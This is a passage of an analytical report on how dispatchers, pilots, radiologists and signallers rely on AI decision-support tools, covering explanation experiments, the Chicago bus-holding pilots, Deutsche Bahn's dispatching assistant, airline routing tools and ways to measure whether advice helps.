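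| Wrong AI predictions they overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions they followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions they overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers with heat maps followed more of the good advice and rejected more of the bad. On average, they were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, which reached 95.6%. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

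The radiologists also became more accurate with heat maps, but for a different reason. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without the heat maps, but the reported averages imply that the heat maps helped them correctly clear more healthy patients, about 77% instead of 68%. Yet they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions with heat maps. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, so it may be chance, but it isn't evidence that heat maps help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

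### Feature weights and similar cases

The Karlsruhe assistant's SHAP display shows how much each number contributed to a score. Experiments with this kind of explanation have been less successful than those with heat maps, which mark a place that people can inspect.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with the help of a model. When participants saw how much each feature had contributed to a prediction, they were no more accurate than without AI support, and they accepted more of the model's wrong predictions. When the explanation instead showed two similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer, over-reliance fell, and people and model together outperformed either alone.

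The similar cases let participants see that the model had been wrong about a comparable person and use the true answers to form their own opinion. Feature weights did not let them do either. Lack of machine learning knowledge does not explain this, since 42% of the participants considered themselves experts in it. But the study had only 26 participants, and Chen and colleagues describe their numerical analysis as exploratory. They also mention an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which examples worked less well than feature weights.

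The method would be harder to apply to short turns, because the records contain no true answers, only what dispatchers did.

On average, explanations add little to the benefit of AI advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People with an AI and an explanation did better than people without any support, but only slightly better than people with the AI alone. Haag also found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, which is a reason to be wary of very large gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed feature weights, similar cases or the changes that would reverse a prediction.

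### Thinking before seeing the advice

People may over-rely on recommendations partly because they don't study the explanations and instead take their presence as a sign of quality. Designers can make it harder to accept a recommendation this way by using what researchers call cognitive forcing, such as hiding the recommendation until the person has made an initial decision or imposing a short wait.

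According to Chen and colleagues, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing helped people rely more appropriately on AI that gave explanations, but took more effort and made the experience worse. Zhang and colleagues also object that people get no support from the software while they are making up their minds. They instead showed pilots the state of nearby airports during normal flight. This worked best in the medical emergency, for which pilots could prepare in advance. It worked less well for the Hamburg closure, because most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. A dispatcher's preparations could become useless in the same way if a demonstration blocked a line that had been running normally all day.

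Forcing people to think first may also strengthen their attachment to a wrong opinion. In an online fact-checking experiment, *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. They also made less effort when the AI seemed confident.

The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the others to people. This would be risky for short turns, because a model with no data on events may be just as confident on the evening of a festival as on any other evening.

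### Where the decisive evidence lies

Most of these results have a common explanation. A highlight helps when it marks the evidence that decides the case and the person can check that evidence on the spot. A factory worker can compare the coloured area with the reference image and see whether a component is missing. A pilot could not learn anything about the traffic in Hanover from the red marks.

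The radiologists' results do not fit this explanation well. They could look for a lesion in the X-ray themselves, but the heat maps did not help them reject wrong predictions. They may have found the marked area harder to judge than the factory workers did, since they had no reference image and highlighting a shadow does not show whether it is a lesion. Alternatively, the heat maps may simply have made the AI more persuasive. With them, the radiologists accepted about ten percentage points more of its correct predictions and seven points more of its wrong ones. Greater persuasiveness would also explain the pilots' choices, but not the factory results, where heat maps led workers to reject more of the wrong predictions.

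The evidence also has to be easy to check, and feature weights make this hard. A person may be able to see every fact the model used, but a weight doesn't show whether the model was right to give a fact so much importance. Chen and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. A busy dispatcher has even more reason to accept the answer without checking the explanation.

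Holstein's yellow highlights marked exactly the right facts but did not significantly improve accuracy. The explanation can still hold if people had already noticed those facts, but it then needs the added condition that a highlight must show people something they would otherwise have missed. With so many conditions, the explanation could be made to fit almost any result afterwards. None of these experiments ran a proper test, which would move the decisive evidence in and out of the highlighted area while keeping everything else the same.

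### From the experiments to a control room

The largest of these experiments used members of the public, who could lose at most a small bonus for getting a house price wrong. The experts were more realistic participants, but there were fewer of them and they worked alone, whereas an airliner normally has two pilots and dispatchers have colleagues within earshot. A second pilot might have pointed out the traffic in Hanover.

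The sessions were also short, at about 90 minutes including the introduction and the interview. Each pilot saw only one doubtful recommendation, after two that nearly everyone accepted. A dispatcher might see hundreds of recommendations in a few months. If most were good, over-reliance could grow, but if false alarms were as frequent as with the sensitive Karlsruhe model, dispatchers would probably stop reading the recommendations.

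Most of the models were simple by current standards. Holstein's was a linear regression, and the pilots' software used a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. A more powerful model with the same inputs would still have had no information about the traffic in Hanover. A system that could request this information from the pilot would be a different kind of aid, and these experiments did not test one.

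Testing dispatchers in the same way would be difficult because there are few of them. An experimenter would need roughly 30 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as six in eight against three in eight, and the Karlsruhe control room has 35 dispatchers in total. A more practical experiment would give every dispatcher many simulated incidents, with and without highlights, and put the decisive fact on the screen in some incidents and in a radio call in others.

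## A field trial of bus holding advice in Chicago

Chicago dispatchers have used software advice while running buses, which the Karlsruhe dispatchers apparently never did. Rodriguez and colleagues ran two pilots on busy routes of the Chicago Transit Authority (CTA), one lasting a week in October 2022 and the other two weeks in November 2023. To their knowledge, nobody had used a reinforcement learning policy in live bus control before. Average waiting times fell in both pilots, but the CTA also assigned extra dispatchers to the routes, so the policy may not have caused the whole reduction.

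These dispatchers, whom the CTA calls supervisors, worked at terminals and stops. They used a web app that listed the buses due at a stop, how late each one was and how long to hold it. The dispatcher relayed the instruction to the driver, then pressed "confirm", which recorded the hold and updated the advice for the following buses.

### How the tool calculates a hold

The even-headway rule holds a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap ahead. With three minutes ahead and nine behind, it gives a hold of three minutes. If the gaps are reversed, it gives no hold, and the dispatcher can only even them out by holding the bus behind.

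The gap ahead is known because the bus in front has already passed, but the gap behind has to be predicted. If a blocked lane puts the next bus 15 minutes behind instead of nine, a three-minute hold leaves gaps of six and 12 minutes. A dispatcher who has heard about the blockage could hold the bus for six minutes instead.

The learned policy's six inputs include both gaps. It also uses the gap in front of the bus ahead, because delays spread from one bus to the next, and the position along the route, because demand and traffic vary from stop to stop. Load and boardings are estimated separately because a hold delays passengers already on board but may benefit those at stops. A neural network estimates the value of each possible hold, and the tool recommends the one with the highest estimate.

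Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the policy to handle drivers who don't fully follow its advice. The simulated drivers held their buses for a random length of time, between half and all of what was recommended. None ignored the advice completely, although some real drivers seem to have done so.

The tool limited what the policy could recommend. On route 81, a bus could leave the terminal at most four minutes early, and the driver had to have a minimum layover first. If a bus couldn't leave until more than five minutes after its scheduled time, the tool recommended no hold. The tool also cut excessively long holds.

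The even-headway rule was the fallback if data were missing or the policy's advice seemed wrong for the situation. The rule needs little data, and a dispatcher can check its answer by halving the difference between two headways, whereas a neural network's output can't be checked by hand.

### When the bus in front is full

The tool can greatly underestimate boardings during an event because it assumes the usual rate for the time of day. Suppose two people a minute normally arrive at a stop, so the estimate after a six-minute gap is 12 people. If a football match has just ended and eight people a minute are arriving, the real number is 48, but the estimate is still 12. Crowds slow buses and widen the gaps, which raises the estimate somewhat, but the tool does not measure the crowd directly.

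This matters most when the bus in front is full. Holding a bus that is close behind another is normally a small inconvenience to people at the next stops, because they have just had a bus. But if that bus had no room, they are still waiting, and a four-minute hold makes them wait four minutes longer. The even-headway rule would recommend the same hold in both cases. A good reason to have dispatchers at stops is that they can see a full bus go past.

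An anonymous CTA driver described such a day in Streetsblog Chicago (2026). On 6 June 2026, a sold-out football match, a baseball game and several festivals filled the buses, and the driver finished a 90-minute trip 45 minutes late. The bus behind briefly overtook the driver's, then met the same crowds. The driver repeatedly pressed the "Delayed" button, but the control centre did not change the trip.

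With the settings of the 2023 pilot, the tool would not have recommended holding any bus more than five minutes late. This would have prevented some bad advice that day but left dispatchers without help for the worst delays. The driver suggested short-turning some buses once they had passed the event area and mostly emptied. To do that, a dispatcher would need to know where the event was and how full the buses were.

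### Cancelled trips and short turns

At the time of the first pilot, the CTA was canceling 15 to 25% of route 81's daily trips because of driver shortages. Garage clerks knew which drivers were absent, but normally reported cancellations by radio or phone, so dispatchers sometimes heard about them late or not at all. During the pilot, the clerks entered cancellations in the app, which then recalculated the gaps and the recommended holds.

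One such entry can change the advice. Suppose buses are due to leave at 7:52, 8:00, 8:08 and 8:16, but the 8:08 has no driver. If the tool still counts the 8:08, the 8:00 bus has a gap of eight minutes on either side and doesn't need a hold. After the clerk cancels the 8:08, the gap behind the 8:00 bus is 16 minutes, so the even-headway rule recommends holding it for four minutes, which makes both gaps 12 minutes.

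The app also showed the driver's scheduled recovery time at the end of the trip and the next change of driver, because staff had said both affected their decisions. Neither is among the policy's six inputs, so the dispatcher had to take them into account.

In the second pilot, the researchers encouraged dispatchers to use other measures they were trained in. The dispatchers short-turned eight very late buses coming from the opposite direction, turning them around a few stops before the terminal so that they could start their next trip on time. The app's predictions and a public tracking map showed which buses were very late, but the dispatchers themselves decided whether to turn one. The buses usually had few passengers on board, and another bus followed soon.

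Most of the turned buses ended up evenly spaced between their neighbours. Dispatchers seem to have also held three of them to correct the spacing after the turn. The results are encouraging, but Rodriguez and colleagues say that eight cases are too few for a systematic analysis. The dispatchers also chose which buses to turn, presumably those for which a short turn looked most promising.

### Waiting times on the two routes

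The first pilot covered the morning and afternoon peaks at the Jefferson Park terminal of route 81, from 17 to 21 October 2022. The second covered 2 to 6 pm on route 66, from 6 to 17 November 2023, with holding at three stops where passengers change to rail lines. The researchers compared each pilot with the two weeks before it.

They calculated the average wait from the average headway H and its standard deviation σ:

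average wait = (H / 2) × (1 + (σ / H)²)

For gaps of three and nine minutes between buses, the mean gap H is six minutes and the standard deviation σ is three, so the average wait is 3.75 minutes. With two gaps of six minutes, the average wait falls to three minutes. Uneven gaps increase the average wait because more people arrive during the long gap, and they also wait longer.

| | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
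|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per day, before and during | 20.7 → 21.2 | 20.9 → 22.2 | 43.3 → 41.7 |
| Average wait in minutes | 7.25 → 6.62 | 8.28 → 6.63 | 5.13 → 4.83 |
| Change in wait | −8.7% | −19.9% | −5.8% |
| Change after adjusting for the number of trips | −6.5% | −15% | −9.3% |
| Load exceeded by one bus in ten | 56.0 → 54.0 | 65.0 → 54.9 | 60.0 → 56.7 |

The adjusted changes are a rough calculation from the published averages. If bus spacing is as uneven during a pilot as before it, 6% more trips shorten the wait by about 6%. The extra trips on route 81 therefore account for about a quarter of the afternoon improvement. Route 66 had fewer trips during its pilot, so the unadjusted figure understates the improvement there.

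The waiting-time formula assumes that everyone can board the first bus, and it leaves out the time people lose on board a held bus. The slowest tenth of trips became slightly faster on both routes, which suggests that holding didn't lengthen the worst journeys but doesn't show how much time passengers on the held buses lost.

On route 66, the location of the improvement is better evidence of its cause than the size. Waiting times were the same or worse before the holding stops, but clearly better after them for the rest of the route. Transfer times from other bus routes followed the same pattern. Better weather or lighter traffic would probably have helped along the whole route, so the most likely cause is something that happened at the holding stops.

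### Why drivers didn't follow the instructions

On route 81, the dispatchers adjusted the departure times of 80 of the 158 trips observed. Only 28 of the 80 buses (35%) left within 45 seconds of the instructed time. Drivers complied less often the further the instructed time was from the scheduled one, and those who didn't comply tended to leave closer to the scheduled time.

This pattern results partly from the 45-second test. A driver who ignores every instruction and leaves on schedule counts as compliant whenever the instructed time is within 45 seconds of the scheduled time. But a driver who is told to leave four minutes early and leaves three minutes early counts as non-compliant.

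Compliance was higher on route 66, where drivers followed 99 of 174 instructions (56.9%). The researchers used a different test there because they had to infer holding from how long each bus stood at the stop. They calculated how much longer it stood than its boardings and alightings would explain, and counted an instruction as followed if this extra time was longer than for 90% of buses without an instruction. If drivers who ignored an instruction still passed this test 10% of the time by chance, the true compliance rate was about 52%.

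Habit and worries about breaks could explain much of the non-compliance. The CTA normally enforces punctuality rules. The researchers told drivers that it had suspended these rules for the pilot, but some drivers may still not have wanted to break them. Some also believed that leaving late would shorten their break at the end of the trip. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that more regular service can make breaks more predictable, but a driver asked to leave late has no guarantee of that benefit.

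Local knowledge could also explain why drivers don't always follow holding instructions. Some of the holding stops on route 66 are just before a traffic signal. Suppose a driver is told to hold for 60 seconds, but the light turns green after 45 and red again at 60. Leaving on the green cuts the hold by 15 seconds. Waiting the full minute means sitting through another red light, and if that lasts 50 seconds, the bus leaves 50 seconds late. The driver who leaves early stays closer to the intended spacing. A driver may also refuse to hold where the bus would block traffic.

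In both pilots, non-compliant drivers tended to have more seniority. This fits either explanation, since senior drivers have firmer habits and also know the signals better. Less experienced drivers might also take longer at stops, in which case the route 66 test would count more of them as compliant even if they ignored the instruction.

Habit and break times seem to explain route 81 better than traffic signals do, because a signal would not systematically push departures towards the timetable. On route 66, signals may well explain some of the early departures, but the published figures don't show how many. The researchers could start by comparing compliance at stops with and without a signal, then check whether drivers who left early had caught a green light, and ask them why they left.

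The benefit of holding also depends on whether the same drivers refuse every time. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a simulation by Phillips and colleagues (2015) in which holding kept 88% of its maximum benefit when every bus had a 50% chance of complying, but the benefit fell substantially when certain vehicles never complied. The link with seniority suggests that some Chicago drivers refuse regularly, so the 88% figure may be too optimistic for Chicago.

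### The model or the extra dispatchers

Both pilots were short and had no comparison route. The results for route 81 come from five days, so an unusually good or bad week could have affected them a lot, even though the researchers found no major disruptions and similar levels of cancelled trips before and during the pilot. *Lessons and Evaluation of a Headway Control Experiment in Washington, D.C.* (Soza-Parra, Cats and colleagues, 2019) also relied on a before-and-after comparison. Such designs are common because operators rarely want to divide a route's buses or days at random.

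A longer pilot would reduce the effect of chance, but it couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the extra dispatchers. One dispatcher normally manages every route at Jefferson Park, and the CTA added a second who dealt only with route 81. On route 66, where nobody had been controlling the gaps between buses, the CTA sent two dispatchers to do it. They had no direct line to drivers, so they had to meet them at the stops. The control centre could already exchange messages with drivers through a touch screen on every bus, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Demonstration by Chicago Transit Authority of a new technology*.

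A dispatcher handling only one route can improve it without a learned policy, for example by noticing cancelled trips earlier and sending buses out more evenly. Before the pilot, the researchers had observed that the afternoon dispatcher on route 81 managed departures less effectively than the morning one. The much larger afternoon improvement could therefore have come from better advice, a second person, or both. On route 66, the eight short turns also contributed to the measured waiting times.

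Even the part due to the software may have little to do with reinforcement learning. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report how many of the instructions came from the learned policy and how many from the even-headway rule. The best evidence for the learned policy comes from a simulation of a Chicago route. In *Cooperative bus holding and stop-skipping*, Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2023) found that the learned approach improved service more than standard headway control. The pilots don't show whether that advantage holds with real traffic and drivers.

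Toronto has tried extra dispatchers without a model. The Toronto Transit Commission (TTC) gave seven routes closer supervision in 2025 and kept four others under regular monitoring, according to its *Bunching and Gapping Pilot Project Update* (2025). The TTC counts a gap as acceptable if it is within 50% of the scheduled headway. From one October week in 2024 to the same week in 2025, the share of acceptable gaps rose by an average of seven percentage points on the seven routes and, on average, didn't change on the other four.

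These results make it plausible that staff alone could have produced much of the improvement in Chicago, but they have weaknesses. One of the seven routes also received four extra vehicles and more running time, while construction and events disrupted four others. The results also depend on the comparison period. On the 7 Bathurst bus route, punctuality at the terminals rose from 84% to 89% between the two October weeks. But it averaged 85.6% after the closer supervision began, slightly below the 87.2% for the first half of the year.

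An operator could isolate the model's effect by keeping the same dispatchers on a route for several months and changing only what their app shows. Each day, the operator would randomly choose whether the app showed the buses and cancellations with no recommended holds, with holds from the even-headway rule, or with holds from the learned policy. Comparing the first two would measure the value of advice, and comparing the last two would show whether reinforcement learning improves on the simpler rule.

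Rodriguez and colleagues expect that dispatchers won't need a dedicated colleague once they know the app better. The pilots didn't test this, and the researchers attribute the higher compliance on route 66 to the dispatcher standing at the stop.

### Later trials

The TTC's *Enhancing Surface Transit* (2025) presents a tool, developed with York University, that recommends holds to Toronto's dispatchers and takes crowding into account. The TTC planned to start its own trial in December 2025, but no results appear to be public. The trial required a temporary dispatcher, so it could have the same problem as Chicago's.

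Munro (2025), in *Bunching & Gapping*, warns that the tool could apply the TTC's lenient standards. On a 10-minute service, the TTC accepts gaps of 5 to 15 minutes, and a tool with the same target would preserve much of the unevenness that passengers notice. Munro also reports that the TTC wants the tool to eventually instruct drivers directly. Nobody would then have to confirm that a hold made sense, so a dispatcher's knowledge of a full bus or a crowded stop would no longer affect the decision.

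Nashville's transit operator plans to add decision support and live passenger counts at important stops to a pilot on a busy bus corridor, according to the website Citizen Portal. Such counts could fill part of the gap in the Chicago tool's data by measuring how many people are waiting instead of estimating the number from an ordinary day.

The CTA seems to have stopped using its own tool. An editor's addition to the driver's article in Streetsblog Chicago says the project appears to have been abandoned, but the editor's source was a reader's comment, not the CTA. Amy Conrad, who manages the CTA's bus scheduling, called bunching a continuing problem in June 2026, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *Transport Chicago's Year of the Bus panel discussed CTA service upgrades* (2026).

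## Records of use in rail, ambulance and airline control rooms

The Chicago pilots lasted three weeks in total, and the staff knew researchers were watching. Ambulance services, railways and airlines have used decision software for years, so their records could show what dispatchers do once they are used to it. Few of these records are public. A university study covers ambulance dispatchers, and Deutsche Bahn has counted how often its staff followed the software's proposals. Most of what is known about the airline tools comes from the companies that make or use them.

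### Ambulance dispatchers and complex events

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, analyses how dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns ambulances to emergencies. They used it less for more complex events, choosing ambulances themselves instead, even though ambulance services introduce such systems largely to help with difficult events.

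This could be good judgement or a lost benefit, depending on what makes an event complex. Suppose a crash requires three ambulances and 20 are free. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, and each leaves different parts of the city without cover. Software can compare them all much faster than a dispatcher can, so choosing by hand probably means slower help or a worse gap in cover. Now suppose one ambulance is enough, but a police officer has just reported that the bridge on the fastest route is closed. The software has no data on the closure, so the dispatcher is right to choose by hand.

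Real events can be complex in many more ways. Wong, Hayes and Moore, in *What Makes Emergency Ambulance Command and Control Complex?*, compared two control centres in New Zealand, where their earlier research had identified 38 factors that contribute to complexity. To interpret a fall in the use of decision support, an ambulance service would have to separate the factors that require more calculation from those that involve missing information. If use fell only with factors that involve missing information, dispatchers would be using the system sensibly.

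In the interview study *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, Swedish ambulance dispatchers described weighing how ill a patient was against the need to keep ambulances spread across the region. They also had to keep reassessing waiting patients. Software can calculate regional coverage, but dispatchers may learn only by phone that a patient is getting worse. The study concludes that automation needs safeguards for contextual judgement. The interviewees were volunteers from a single national provider, and their accounts don't show when dispatchers are right to disregard the software.

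*Between Compliance and Complexity* names the system's transparency and dispatchers' trust as critical factors. Low trust would explain the pattern, but the same pattern would appear if dispatchers trusted the system within limits and recognised when an event went beyond them.

Selective use also distorts comparisons of results. In a hypothetical service, 800 of 1,000 events are simple and help arrives after an average of eight minutes. The other 200 are complex and help takes an average of 14 minutes. The system doesn't affect either time. Dispatchers use it for 80% of the simple events and 40% of the complex ones. The average wait is then 8.7 minutes when they use the system and 10.6 minutes when they don't, so a system with no effect on waits appears to save almost two minutes. Its overall usage rate is also a respectable 72%, although dispatchers don't use it for most of the complex events.

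Only a fair comparison can show whether such a system helps, and few exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a research review, lists five studies of software that supports dispatch decisions. Three developed and tested models on past data, one compared a language model's answers with those of experts, and one was a randomised trial. Good results on past data may not carry over to a control room. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Blomberg and colleagues as an example of an algorithm with impressive test results that failed to improve decisions in a working ambulance service.

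### British signallers and automatic route setting

Signallers are control-room staff who set the route for each train and so decide which goes first at a junction. In modern British signalling centres, Automatic Route Setting has done much of this work since the late 1980s. It sets routes from timetable information and uses complex algorithms to resolve conflicts between trains. In *Impact of automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compare three levels of automation. At the lowest level, the signaller is responsible for every train movement. At the middle level, trains follow predefined paths, and the highest level is Automatic Route Setting.

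Unlike a system that only recommends routes, Automatic Route Setting acts unless the signaller intervenes. A signaller who does nothing may agree with the route, may not have noticed it or may be busy elsewhere. The number of interventions is therefore a poor guide to the automation's quality.

Most research on trust in automation had taken place in laboratories, and Balfe and colleagues wanted to study it at work. For *Understanding is key*, they observed experienced operators in four signalling centres for 90 minutes and sorted their activities into five categories. They stress the importance of signallers understanding the system. Interviews with ten users, in *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011), also highlighted this understanding and how well signallers could predict what the automation would do.

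Signallers need to be able to predict the software's choices because they have to step in before it sets the route. Suppose a late express and a punctual local train are approaching a junction, and the signaller has heard by phone that the local will be stuck at the next station with a door fault. If the software always gives priority to the punctual train, the signaller can foresee the mistake and change the order in time. If its choices are hard to predict, the signaller has to watch the junction until the last moment or take control of the junction in advance.

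A signaller who takes control in advance may then choose the same order the software would have chosen. Such an intervention doesn't help passengers and is little evidence of the algorithm's quality. A better algorithm could even lead to more of these interventions if its choices became harder to follow.

### How Deutsche Bahn's assistant works

Deutsche Bahn, the German state-owned railway, has an assistant called ADA-PMB for the dispatchers who manage traffic on its tracks. Richta, who leads the team responsible for it, describes how it works in conference slides titled *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)* (2025). The slides are a company source, but they include counts from daily use.

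ADA-PMB identifies conflicts, such as two trains due at a junction at the same time, and proposes which should go first, where one should overtake the other or which track to use. The screen shows the place, the train, its delay and the time left to contact the signaller. The dispatcher decides whether to accept the proposal, and the signaller checks that it is safe and carries it out.

An optimiser calculates the proposals by minimising the total delay at stops. In an invented example, train A reaches a junction at 12:00 and train B at 12:01, and they have to pass at least three minutes apart. If A goes first, B loses two minutes. If B goes first, A can't pass until 12:04 and loses four. Letting A go first causes less delay at the junction, but if A is slow and B loses five more minutes behind it, the total is seven minutes against four. The best order at one junction therefore depends on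 what happens further along the line, so the optimiser plans for all trains in its area together.

Ten such yes-or-no choices already give 1,024 combinations. The program uses branch and bound, a method that avoids calculating them all. It fixes some of the choices and works out the lowest total delay that any plan containing them could achieve. If that delay is higher than the delay in a plan it has already found, it discards every plan containing those choices. It is meant to finish within 60 seconds on lines with mixed traffic and within 30 on suburban railways. Large areas would take too long, so Deutsche Bahn divides them up and passes information between neighbouring areas to keep the proposals consistent.

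Machine learning supports the optimiser with hints about where to start searching. Many hints come from the previous solution. For trains that solution doesn't cover, a trained model suggests a speed profile, which improves performance by up to about 10%. Deutsche Bahn also tested a model that suggested whether two trains should swap places, but it brought no significant improvement and the company doesn't use it. The optimiser therefore still makes that decision, which is the one closest to a dispatcher's own judgement.

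Deutsche Bahn also had a legal reason to prefer optimisation. The two-part magazine article *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (Richta, 2025) explains that the infrastructure company must be able to prove that it treats all train operators equally. An optimiser has an explicit goal and constraints, which the company could disclose to the regulator.

This makes the assistant easier to check, but equal treatment may also limit which local facts it can use. Richta lists the inputs as the tracks and their closures, the timetable and data on the trains, and doesn't mention crowds on platforms. If Deutsche Bahn gave priority to the fuller train, operators with emptier trains might object, even if the change saved passengers time overall.

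Closures are among the inputs, but somebody has to record them correctly. In the article's second part, Richta warns that operational data often come partly from error-prone manual entry, and that staff sometimes use data fields in ways the documentation doesn't describe. If a track has reopened but the system still lists it as closed, the optimiser will plan as if it were closed. Richta also warns that people tend to expect too much of such software and then lose all trust in it after a single error. Training should therefore cover the situations in which staff shouldn't use the tool.

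### Seven in ten proposals followed

Deutsche Bahn began piloting its assistant in 2020 on Berlin's suburban railway, where all trains run at similar speeds, and has since ended that pilot. It first tried the assistant with mixed traffic in November 2022, between Frankfurt and Hanau, where about 500 trains run each day. In March 2025 it started a pilot between Munich and Lindau. Signallers there also use the assistant's proposals on stretches that no dispatcher monitors, where only they can notice that a proposal ignores a local fact.

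The best figures come from the Frankfurt area, where staff analysed proposals about the order in which trains join a line. Staff followed 7,183 of the 10,231 proposals, or about 70%. When trains ran as proposed, their position relative to the timetable improved by an estimated 100 seconds on average.

The slides don't show how the analysts decided that staff had followed a proposal. If they compared the proposals with the order in which trains ran, they also counted cases where the dispatcher would have chosen that order anyway or never looked at the screen. The other 3,048 proposals are just as ambiguous, because the dispatcher may have had a better idea or run out of time to reach the signaller. That time limit is presumably why the screen shows the time left.

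The 100 seconds could be distorted in the same way as the invented ambulance figures. If dispatchers followed the proposals mainly when traffic was manageable, those trains would probably have recovered more time even without the software. The effect also varied widely between locations. It was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station. Richta links the weak result to measuring trains at the start or end of their journeys. Many passengers get off at the main station, so they may have gained much less than 100 seconds.

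In Stuttgart and Munich, Deutsche Bahn's regional passenger company uses a separate assistant based on reinforcement learning. Richta says it reduces delays and eases dispatchers' workload, but gives no figures.

Deutsche Bahn had described an early prototype for Stuttgart's suburban railway five years earlier. In *Wie kann die KI helfen, bessere Dispositionsentscheidungen zu treffen?*, Thiele, Carl and colleagues (2020) explain why, unlike the Karlsruhe developers, they did not train a model on dispatchers' past decisions. They had too few records of those decisions and no good way to judge their effects, and the timetable or the tracks changed every year.

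Their prototype instead learned to control a simulated junction. Its only inputs were which sections of track were occupied, and its reward was the trains' average speed. Thiele and colleagues mention festivals, football matches and heavy rain among the things dispatchers deal with, but the prototype's inputs and reward covered none of these, nor the number of passengers on each train.

### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

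Airline dispatchers plan each flight's route and follow the flight from the ground. Alaska Airlines has used a tool called Flyways since 2021, according to WUFT's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The tool combines data on air traffic, wind and weather to predict conditions and suggest more efficient routes. Dispatchers can compare several options and make the final choice.

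Alaska claims that Flyways saves tens of thousands of flight hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. The airline operates about 1,500 flights a day, so the fuel saving is less than two gallons per flight. The two claims are also hard to reconcile. Even at 20,000 hours a year, the fuel saving would be only 50 gallons for each hour saved, and an airliner burns several hundred gallons an hour. The figures may cover different periods or may have been calculated differently.

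A manager at Alaska said that dispatchers were sceptical at first but came round fairly quickly once they saw the results. This is plausible, since a dispatcher can check a flight's fuel use and arrival time soon after it lands, whereas a tram dispatcher gets no such feedback on a short turn. But the manager was speaking for the dispatchers, and neither this account nor the savings show how often they accept a suggested route or why they reject one.

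### SMART at three Washington airports

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has hired Air Space Intelligence, the maker of Flyways, to build a similar tool for the whole country. The $875 million system is called SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The FAA launched it on 21 September 2026 at three major airports in the Washington area, according to an NPR report published by WVIA, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

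SMART is for traffic managers, who plan the overall flow of flights. Air traffic controllers still keep aircraft separated. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, another NPR report, that SMART draws on more than 200 data sources, including those on congestion, turbulence and runway closures. It recommends changes to routes and schedules, and the traffic manager decides whether to adopt them.

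Officials promise that the AI air traffic control tool will bring fewer delays, less stress for controllers and cheaper travel. Don Beyer, a congressman from northern Virginia, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as guinea pigs for an unproven system. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Beyer later said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries. Dave Riley, a former controller, called the tool a step in the right direction but doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers, who often have to work overtime.

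The controllers' union, which had no part in designing or testing SMART, raises the objection most relevant to local knowledge. Traffic managers will make the decisions, but controllers have to handle the resulting traffic. Controllers may know, for example, that a route that looks free will be hard to manage with the staff on duty that evening. Even a system with 200 data sources will miss this if none of them includes it.

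By early October the pilot had run for only two weeks, too short a time for convincing results. A before-and-after comparison would also have the same weakness as in Chicago. On launch day, for example, a blown circuit and a severed backup cable forced the FAA to pause flights in the Northeast, including at two New York airports.

### The same acceptance rate in three control rooms

Even if the FAA or Alaska published an acceptance rate, comparing it with Deutsche Bahn's 70% could be misleading, because a rate of 70% can arise in very different ways. In the invented example below, three control rooms each receive 1,000 recommendations and follow 700.

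| | Good advice | Over-reliance | Trivial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed, same decision as without the advice | 200 | 200 | 690 |
| Followed, better decision because of the advice | 450 | 150 | 5 |
| Followed, worse decision because of the advice | 50 | 350 | 5 |
| Rejected | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Better decisions minus worse ones | +400 | −200 | 0 |

In the first control room, the software improves many decisions. In the second, dispatchers follow it when they should trust their own knowledge, and passengers would be better off without it. In the third, it mostly proposes what dispatchers would have done anyway. Similarly, nearly all the airline pilots in the simulator chose Paris with or without a recommendation.

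A change in the acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. If the rate rises from 70% to 90% over a year, the software may have improved, dispatchers may have stopped checking it, or the developers may have started showing only obvious proposals. A manager who sets a target of 90% encourages the last two, because dispatchers can meet the target by no longer objecting and developers can meet it by leaving out difficult cases.

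### Records that would tell them apart

An operator first needs to know what dispatchers would have done without the advice. To find out, it could have the software calculate every proposal but hide a random tenth of them. Dispatchers would handle those cases as they did before they had the tool. With about 10,000 proposals, as in Frankfurt, roughly 1,000 would be hidden. If trains ran as proposed in 70% of the visible cases and 60% of the hidden ones, the advice changed about ten decisions in every 100, give or take about three.

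The same random split shows whether the changes helped, because visible and hidden cases would otherwise be alike on average. The operator should compare the delays of all trains affected, since a proposal may help one train while delaying another. It should also include rejected proposals, because leaving them out would bring back the distortion that arises when dispatchers choose which proposals to follow.

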